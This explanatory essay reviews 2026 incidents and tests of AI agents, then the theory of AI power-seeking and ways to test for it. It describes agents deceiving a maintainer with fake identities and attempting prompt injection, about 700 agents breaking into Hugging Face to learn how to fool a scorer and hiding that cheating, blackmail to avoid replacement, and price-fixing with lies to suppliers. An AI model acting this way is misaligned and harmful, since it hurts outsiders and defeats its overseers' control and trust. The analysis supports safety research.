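Each agent's task was to solve a security challenge inside a simulated network, for instance by finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. It ran the challenges 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Its totals imply this breakdown:

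| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained activity that a single Mythos 5 agent began, so the 21% can't be used as an estimate of how likely a fresh agent is to do the same.

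In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a real maintainer to approve the code. On a forum, these identities would be a puppet cluster, a set of accounts that look independent but have one operator.

A GitHub user then publicly identified the code as malicious. According to The Record, the agent rewrote the history of its changes and claimed it had included the malicious part by accident. It also arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look like independent feedback. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

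The same agent also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. It tried prompt injection without being told to, planting instructions where it expected other automated systems to read them.

AISI says nobody instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Nobody told it to leave outsiders alone either, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents did the same in other runs where they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

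In a passage of its technical report that Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent in a simulated network might mistake a GitHub maintainer for part of the exercise. That would make its conduct less alarming as evidence of what the model would knowingly do to people, but the maintainer was still a real person.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

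Earlier in July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. Under the instructions, an agent that used any other route would fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone.

The best account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote for themselves as they worked.

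An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises can't be solved in the intended way. On 8 July, an agent with one of these exercises found a place where it could leave messages for others and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat.

On 11 July, the agents' search for a way to cheat turned into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part and gained access to private database records and code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped running. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

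Seven hundred of the 1,200 agents (58%) took part in the attack. That share understates how readily agents joined, because some of the 1,200 were not running when the attack began. Of the 533 active agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% took part.

About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal OpenAI research model that was not meant for release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI operated all of them, which makes this board different from a forum like Moltbook.

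### How agents drew others in

Most agents needed no persuasion. Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to tag the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
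| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment. Agents mainly joined because others had posted a discovery that looked useful.

Assignments mattered more in the cheating projects that led up to the attack. One long-running agent became the chief organiser and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the board's total while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed part of the work to others. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the organiser. No Moltbook study documents an account with that much control over what other agents did.

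Some projects needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' own exercise. The organiser appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little computing budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. ARVO36861B told KAM1196A that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save "hundreds" of others, and that it should keep its commitment. KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness and the benefit to others mattered more. Wijk and colleagues think KAM1196A went ahead but couldn't confirm it. Another agent, which still had a very large budget, worried about giving up its own chance until other agents talked it into a sacrifice.

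In this case, agents pressured other agents with no person directing them, something the Moltbook data have never clearly shown. None of the messages Wijk and colleagues quote contains a threat. The recruiters appealed to a promise and to the common good, so most of this pressure was persuasion rather than coercion. But claimed authority played some part, since KAM1196A had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective."

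The agents also had more reason to trust each other than strangers on a forum do, because most were copies of one model working on similar exercises. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases, so they may have taken a request from the board as a legitimate instruction.

Even so, they ran into the same identity problem as Moltbook. On 13 July, one agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. At least 19 agents began publishing keys for cryptographic signatures so that others could check who wrote a message. One agent then apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

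### Did any agents object?

Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One gave its reasons for carrying on as "task impossible, peers doing it".

Wijk and colleagues describe a few exceptions:

- One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it.
- Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use login details it had no right to.
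- A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to request access, through an account that was not its own, and asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent gave up the idea.

Agent 38148C vetoed the misleading email while it was helping to break into a company. It appears to be the same agent whose discoveries had opened the way into Hugging Face. Perhaps the model had learned to treat deceiving a person as more clearly wrong than breaking into a computer system, although a single case can't establish that.

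No agent is known to have reported this to a person. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others said they had no way to do it, though they hadn't looked for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, a poor substitute because nearly every other agent there was taking part.

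### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the data that proved success, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting it the wrong way. According to the AI tools' classification, learning about the scorer was the primary motive of about 60% of the 100 agents, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records.

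OpenAI wasn't running such a check. The agents had read about the check in the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they could have passed without any of their later efforts.

A second motive was to help the group. Many agents shared discoveries that brought them no benefit, and Wijk and colleagues did not notice any that used the others' work without contributing. One agent called its contribution "altruistic". What the agents wrote may not fully explain their behavior, but giving up their own chances to help the others is at least consistent with what they wrote.

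The transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, read most of them. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but say they might not have noticed. The counts of messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the percentages for motives. The number of agents that considered telling a person could also be low partly because the search missed some.

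### Blackmail in an invented company

Researchers had seen agents act against people in controlled tests a year earlier. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. The prompt gave the agent a goal, such as advancing American industrial competitiveness. The agent learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The prompt contained no instruction to use the affair against him.

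Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These models date from 2025, so the rates don't describe current models.

The main objection is that the researchers left the agent few other options. They made blackmail the obvious way to avoid replacement, and placed the affair and the deadline close together among a handful of emails. Training on a lot of fiction might well lead a model to treat these as details it was supposed to connect. Anthropic acknowledged both limitations. The 96% measures what a model does when its testers have left it few alternatives, and gives almost no indication of how often an agent at work would end up in that situation.

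However, the objection is weaker than it seems. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 considered whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The opposite pattern would be more likely if the model had been playing along with a story, although what a model writes about its beliefs isn't always reliable. The model could also have done nothing and accepted replacement in any of the runs.

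### Price-fixing in a simulated market

The San Francisco start-up Andon Labs runs tests that give agents a much wider choice of honest options. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. According to TechFeed, the model negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and deals with customers, and is scored only on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know their rivals are AI agents but not which models.

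Agents from Anthropic's Claude family have repeatedly fixed prices in the Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there, according to Futurism. In the version without rivals, it made just over $8,000 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro made just under $5,500.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than its predecessors did, and found no cases of the deception that those models had shown. Opus 4.8 also earned much less. Its honesty may not explain the lower earnings, because it lost money in ways typical of much weaker models, such as paying suppliers that turned out to be scams.

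The deception returned with Claude Fable 5. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In Arena matches against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose price-fixing. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

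Claude Opus 5 went further in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that it made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces with rivals across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It noted at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices and a division of products between sellers.

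Breaking a truce, an agreement to keep prices up, deceives the other seller but usually helps customers, so the model that broke the most truces did not necessarily do the most harm. That model also didn't win the Arena round of 24 July, in which GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. TechFeed presents the vending results as a direct challenge to that claim, but a model may rarely deceive people across a wide range of tests and still do so often in a contest that rewards only money.

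An agent in the Arena could always have competed fairly by charging less, buying more cheaply or stocking different products, so it is hard to argue that the testers left it no other option. A better objection is that the market is a game. No real customer overpaid, and the rules gave the agent no reason to care whether one did. Its conduct there may not show how it would act in a real market, just as a person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work. Opus 5's remark about the Sherman Act weakens this objection because it suggests that the model was, at least briefly, applying real law to its situation.

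### Who chose the goal, the means and the target?

Earlier, mixed cases called for judging each part of an act separately. Applied here, and taking the matplotlib operator's statement at face value, that gives the following:

| Case | Goal | Means | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | Operator: get fixes into scientific software | Agent, on a blog the operator had asked for | Agent |
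| AISI tests | AISI: solve a security challenge | Agent | Agent |
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI: solve a hacking exercise. Agents added the aim of helping each other | Agents, against their instructions | Agents |
| Blackmail test | Researchers, though nobody told the agent to avoid replacement | Agent, with material the researchers had planted | Researchers |
| Vending market | Andon Labs: make the most money | Agent | Andon Labs, which supplied the rivals and suppliers |

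In every case, people set the main goal. The agents came closest to having a goal of their own on the message board, where some gave up their own exercise for others although OpenAI had not instructed them to.

The incidents differ from the controlled tests most clearly in the last column. In the tests, the researchers supplied everyone the agent could harm, but in the incidents, agents targeted people and companies that their instructions had not named, because a maintainer had refused their code or an outsider seemed to have something they needed. A test limited to targets the researchers supplied can't measure how often that happens.

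Clearer instructions might not have prevented it. AISI had set no explicit limit on its agents' dealings with outsiders, but OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified flaw, and about 700 of them attacked another company anyway. The two groups ran mostly on different models and did different tasks, so comparing them isn't a fair test of how much an explicit limit helps. But the OpenAI agents discussed their limit at length and spent much of their effort hiding that they had broken it.

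## Is this power-seeking?

An account can be influence-seeking without having any aim. Power-seeking is a narrower term for gaining or keeping resources, influence or options because they help with almost any goal. That motive is hard to establish because doing so requires identifying a goal and a reason why power would serve it.

### Why very different goals could lead to power

The theory is older than today's language models. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that even an AI system with a harmless goal would tend to improve itself, resist changes to its goal, protect itself from harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers counteracted them.

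*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues as a step towards something else. According to the thesis, a few instrumental goals improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes surviving, keeping final goals unchanged, reasoning better, improving technology and acquiring more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and few people feel an urge to file a tax return even though doing so serves most people's aims.

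One of Bostrom's examples resembles the Hugging Face attack. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources after making them, to check repeatedly that there were 32. The agents that broke into Hugging Face already knew how to produce the proof of success, but most carried on in order to learn how a scorer would judge it.

Bostrom also points out that software agents can copy themselves, so an agent may have little reason to preserve one particular copy if others will pursue the same goal. That could explain why some agents on the message board gave up their own exercises for the group, though the agent KAM1196A cited fairness as one of its reasons.

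Instrumental convergence gives no strong reason to expect an ordinary Moltbook account to try to take control of the forum. Bostrom notes that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that can't easily use them, or that competes with others of similar ability. Both conditions apply to an ordinary account, which collects karma that has very little use and is surrounded by thousands of similar accounts.

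### When Carlsmith would expect it

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents achieve many kinds of objectives in their environment. Carlsmith is concerned with misaligned power-seeking, in which a problem with an AI system's objectives leads it to actively try to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend.

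He gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends electricity to only one of two towns. This is harmful, but it isn't power-seeking. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted people who tried to take the grid away from it.

Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capabilities.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or business strategy.
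- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power, and it uses those predictions in its plans.

The capability condition is meant to pick out systems that could threaten humanity, so an agent can seek power on a small scale without meeting it. The other two conditions are more useful here. A script that posts token-minting lines doesn't plan. A model playing a king may write fluently about power without using what it writes to decide what to do, just as, in Carlsmith's example, a model can write a business plan on request without having a business. The chief organiser on the OpenAI agents' message board was clearly planning, since it sent out hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters.

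*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as separate claims. It lists a further kind of awareness as a precondition, which is that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. AISI was unsure whether its agent knew it was deceiving real people, which is a question about much the same ability.

An early OpenAI experiment shows that AI agents can learn to take control of resources without being rewarded for doing so. Two teams of simple agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying hidden, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to lock blocks in place as barricades, and then to lock away the ramps that the seekers used to get over the barricades. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary case of resource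 acquisition, but acknowledges that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

Sceptics object that intelligence doesn't imply ambition. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Carlsmith quotes, denies that "intelligent agents must turn into ruthless conquistadors". Others argue that people seek power because evolution selected for it, and that AI systems have no such history. Carlsmith answers that power is useful to an agent wherever its objectives came from, so the argument doesn't depend on a comparison with people. He adds that most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, even though they won't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company.

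He takes more seriously the possibility that models will never consider power-seeking plans, even ones that would work, because developers train them not to seek power visibly. He also says this is one of the places where the abstract concepts in his argument are most likely to mislead.

### Power as an average over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave power a mathematical definition. They ask how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the many different things it might turn out to want:

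$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here s is the agent's position, and R is a reward function, which assigns each position a number for how much the agent values being there. V* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change that, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

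Suppose an agent can move to any of n outcomes in one step and stay there, and each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The agent will choose the best outcome, whose reward averages n/(n + 1):

| Outcomes within reach | Power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.91 |

Options are therefore valuable even before the agent has a use for them, though each new one adds less value than the last. Money in a wallet fits this definition well because it can buy many things. Karma fits only to the extent that it makes something possible, such as a place on the Hot list. KingMolt's points gave it power in this sense only if they gave it new options.

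The theorems show why the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open. Suppose going left leads to one outcome and going right leads to a choice of two, and the three rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in some order. The 0.9 is on the right in four of the six possible orders. Turner and colleagues prove more general versions by showing that, for every reward function that favours the side with fewer options, swapping rewards produces one that favours the side with more.

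An agent that is switched off has no further options. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward should therefore avoid being switched off, if the environment allows. In Pac-Man, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are unrelated to the game's score.

However, gaining more power is not always the best move. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an agent can move to a position that offers three outcomes and has a power of 0.75, or to one that offers only two of those outcomes and has a power of 0.67. The second move is best for two thirds of reward functions because it leads more directly to the two outcomes the positions share. An agent with a fixed goal may have no reason to gather extra options on the way to it.

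The word "most" can also mislead, because the theorems count every arrangement of rewards equally, while developers try to choose good ones. The results apply to perfect decision-makers that can fully observe an environment with a finite number of possible states. Turner and his co-authors warn that trained systems are rarely optimal and that their results "do not mathematically prove" that superintelligent agents will seek power.

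*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument from perfect decision-makers to many others that can be directed towards different outcomes by changing a setting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies this to trained systems, but only to the extent that they optimise the reward developers trained them on.

A Moltbook agent may not meet that condition. Its language model produces text from its training and context, and nobody has identified a single reward that the agent tries to maximise on the forum. Changing its SOUL.md redirects it, so the file looks a little like the setting in the theorem, but a persona file often describes manners and opinions rather than an outcome to achieve. The philosopher David Thorstad raises broader objections to such theorems, including the one by Turner and colleagues, in *What power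 seeking theorems do not show*.

The two definitions can classify the same act differently. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, one action seeks more power than another if it leads to positions with more power, whatever caused the action. A script that fills a wallet would qualify. Carlsmith's definition also depends on whether the system was planning and whether its designers intended the result.

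### How influence-seeking could spread by itself

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2019 post, *What failure looks like*, that behaviour that gains influence can become common without any agent wanting power. He gave organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth as examples of patterns that expand their own influence. Such patterns can come to dominate the system they are in unless competition or deliberate suppression stops them.

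Christiano's main example is the training of AI models, in which developers keep the versions that perform well. A version that sought influence would also perform well, because doing so would get it more influence. He thinks the argument applies equally to a whole economy of interacting agents.

A comment under the post points out that the news site Vox misread "influence" as influence over people. The commenter argues that selection favours systems that increase their own power and numbers. Karma is social influence, so it matters to this argument only if it leads to more copies of whatever earned it.

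*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes a similar comparison with evolution. Developers, customers and regulators decide which models to use, copy or ban, and those decisions act like natural selection. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), competition may gradually make some of the agents' original goals rarer. Competition can also give an agent whose only goal is survival a good reason to seek power, if others might attack it and nobody will protect it.

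A style of post, a skill or a persona file could spread on a forum. An agent can imitate a post from its feed. An operator can copy a persona that did well, or keep successful accounts running and abandon the others.

Suppose 1% of posts use an attention-seeking style, and agents copy it 10% more often than other styles. The ratio of that style to all others grows by a factor of 1.1 in each round of copying. After 48 rounds, or one day if agents copy something at every half-hourly heartbeat, the style would account for about half of all posts. But if one copy in ten loses the style, the factor drops to about 0.99 and the style slowly dies out. These numbers are invented, but the example shows how much the argument depends on accurate copying.

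The evidence of accurate copying on Moltbook is weak. Other agents wrote their own versions of Zenity Labs' posts about an "agent mesh", but Li, Li and Zhou found that agents hardly changed their writing in response to feedback. Selection for high-volume posting could explain why ten accounts dominated Exame's sample by the summer, but so could the departure of nearly all the others.

Instruction files also change what selection can act on, because much of what stays the same about an agent from day to day is in its SOUL.md, which its operator can edit. If attention-seeking personas spread, it will mostly be because people copy the files, which is closer to how successful spam spreads than to a population of agents evolving to seek power.

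An agent that revises its own SOUL.md, as MJ Rathbun may have done, could get around its operator by writing a more ambitious version and passing it on to its later sessions.

Moltbook's own files work against gradual selection because a single edit reaches every agent that downloads them. But agents don't seem to follow these files reliably, judging by their weak response to the March checklist.

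### Other explanations

**Imitation.** Language models learned from a great deal of science fiction and from forums such as Reddit. On a Reddit-like site for AI agents, a plausible next post is one in which a machine declares itself king, founds a religion or plans to escape human control. A model can write such a post without seeking power, which would explain why so many Moltbook villains are stock characters and why they rarely follow up their threats.

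Imitation explains the Hugging Face attack less well, because the agents spent days on detailed technical work that served their task but would make a poor story. Imitation can also be dangerous when an agent has tools, since a model playing a thief can use a real password.

**Following instructions.** People set up the accounts, and many probably asked for the characters that alarmed readers. Cobus Greyling holds the strongest version of this view. Harlan Stewart, whose institute has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also thought that people had written some of the content and chosen the topics for some of the rest.

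This is a good explanation for a self-declared ruler or a token promoter. It can't explain agents that broke a rule in their instructions, such as those at OpenAI. It only partly explains MJ Rathbun, whose persona file encouraged it to push back but didn't name anyone to attack.

**An agent that wants only a good result on its assignment may still do serious harm to get it.** Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models that routinely cheat to score well, for example by writing the expected answers to a test directly into their code. It calls this "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation, and describes it as "still somewhat incoherent" in current systems.

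The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation closely, since nearly all the sampled attackers were interested in the scorer. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because Redwood Research argues that such motives could eventually lead capable systems to disempower people. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that if developers remove only the models that cheat noticeably, they may be left with influence-seeking models that are harder to detect.

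**Early power-seeking.** Carlsmith's 2021 examples of power-seeking include hacking, gaining unauthorised access to information, impersonating humans and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems. Agents did all of these in OpenAI's and AISI's tests in July 2026. Claude Fable 5's plan to control a rival's supplies in the simulated vending market is an even clearer example of seeking power as a means to an end.

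But Andon Labs had asked for the highest possible bank balance, and controlling a competitor's supplies is an ordinary, if ruthless, way to get it. Carlsmith's definition covers only power-seeking that the designers did not intend. It is debatable whether a designer who rewards only profit can call such a plan unintended.

The last two explanations overlap, since instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with narrow tasks will seek resources that are useful for almost anything. But the two explanations predict different behavior once the task no longer needs the resource. An agent that wanted only a score would have no reason to keep stolen login details after getting the score, while an agent seeking power would try to keep them for later use.

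### Four tests

The theory suggests four ways to tell power-seeking from behaviour that merely looks like it. All of them would be easier to apply in an experiment than on a live forum.

1. **Is the influence a means to something else?** Researchers could run the same agents on two copies of a forum, one where karma unlocks useful tools and one where it is only a number. Agents that want karma for what it brings should work harder for it on the first. A few might value power for its own sake, a possibility Carlsmith mentions but sets aside, and this test would miss them.
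2. **Does the behaviour persist when prompts and names change?** Instrumental convergence predicts similar behaviour under many different goals. If an agent stops issuing decrees when somebody renames it and removes the king from its SOUL.md, the decrees belonged to the role.
3. **Does the agent bear a cost for it?** Posting is almost free, so frequent posting says little about what an agent values. Giving up part of a limited computing budget, or a chance to finish its task, says more.
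4. **Does it resist losing what it gained?** The theory covers keeping power as well as gaining it. An agent might hide an account, copy a stolen password to a second place or try to stop an operator from removing its access.

The table applies these tests to four cases described earlier.

| Case | Means to something else? | Persists under other prompts and names? | Bore a cost? | Resisted losing it? |
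|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty posts | Possibly, since tokens soon carried the same names | Untested | None known | None known |
| Token promoters | Yes: reach attracts buyers, but operators probably keep the money | Untested, and many posts need no model | Very little | None known |
| Attack on Shambaugh | Possibly, to get its code accepted, though it may only have been retaliation | Untested, and the persona encouraged conflict | None known | No: it published an apology |
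| Hugging Face message board | Yes: access to systems, mainly to learn about the scorer | Partly: two models on many exercises, all run by OpenAI | Yes: some gave up their own exercise | Unclear: they tried to hide their cheating |

The sovereignty posts provide the least evidence of power-seeking. Even their possible link to tokens suggests a person trying to make money at least as much as it suggests an agent trying to. MJ Rathbun's apology is only weak evidence against power-seeking, because the agent's operator had told it to act more professionally after the angry reactions.

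The message board case comes closest to power-seeking. Its agents took resources nobody had offered them, including login details that could be useful for many purposes. It is harder to interpret why some agents sacrificed their exercises, which helped the group but gained them no power for themselves. This could be power-seeking by a group of near-identical copies, which would fit Bostrom's remark about software agents, or it could be cooperation that OpenAI had trained into them. Hiding the cheating protected a score rather than continued access.

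Two controlled tests from 2025 and 2026 measure parts of this in more recent models. Anthropic's blackmail experiment tested resistance to loss by giving an agent that was about to be replaced a way to prevent it. The experiment covered several developers' models, so the result doesn't depend on one developer's training. Andon Labs' business simulations tested power as a means. Claude Fable 5 also formed cartels outside the Arena, which suggests that the behaviour was not tied to one scenario. Both set-ups are too limited to show how often agents on a forum seek power.

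An agent could also fail all four tests and still seek power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that trying to take over makes sense for an AI only if the AI has a realistic chance of success. An agent without that chance would have good reason to wait. Christiano likewise expects influence-seeking systems to begin by making themselves useful and looking as harmless as possible.

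If he is right, a capable influence-seeker on Moltbook would behave less like the accounts that called themselves kings and more like those that offered registration tools or secure connections that other agents came to depend on. An honest operator would offer the same tools for ordinary reasons, and readers of the forum's public posts could not tell the two apart until one of them used that dependence for another purpose.
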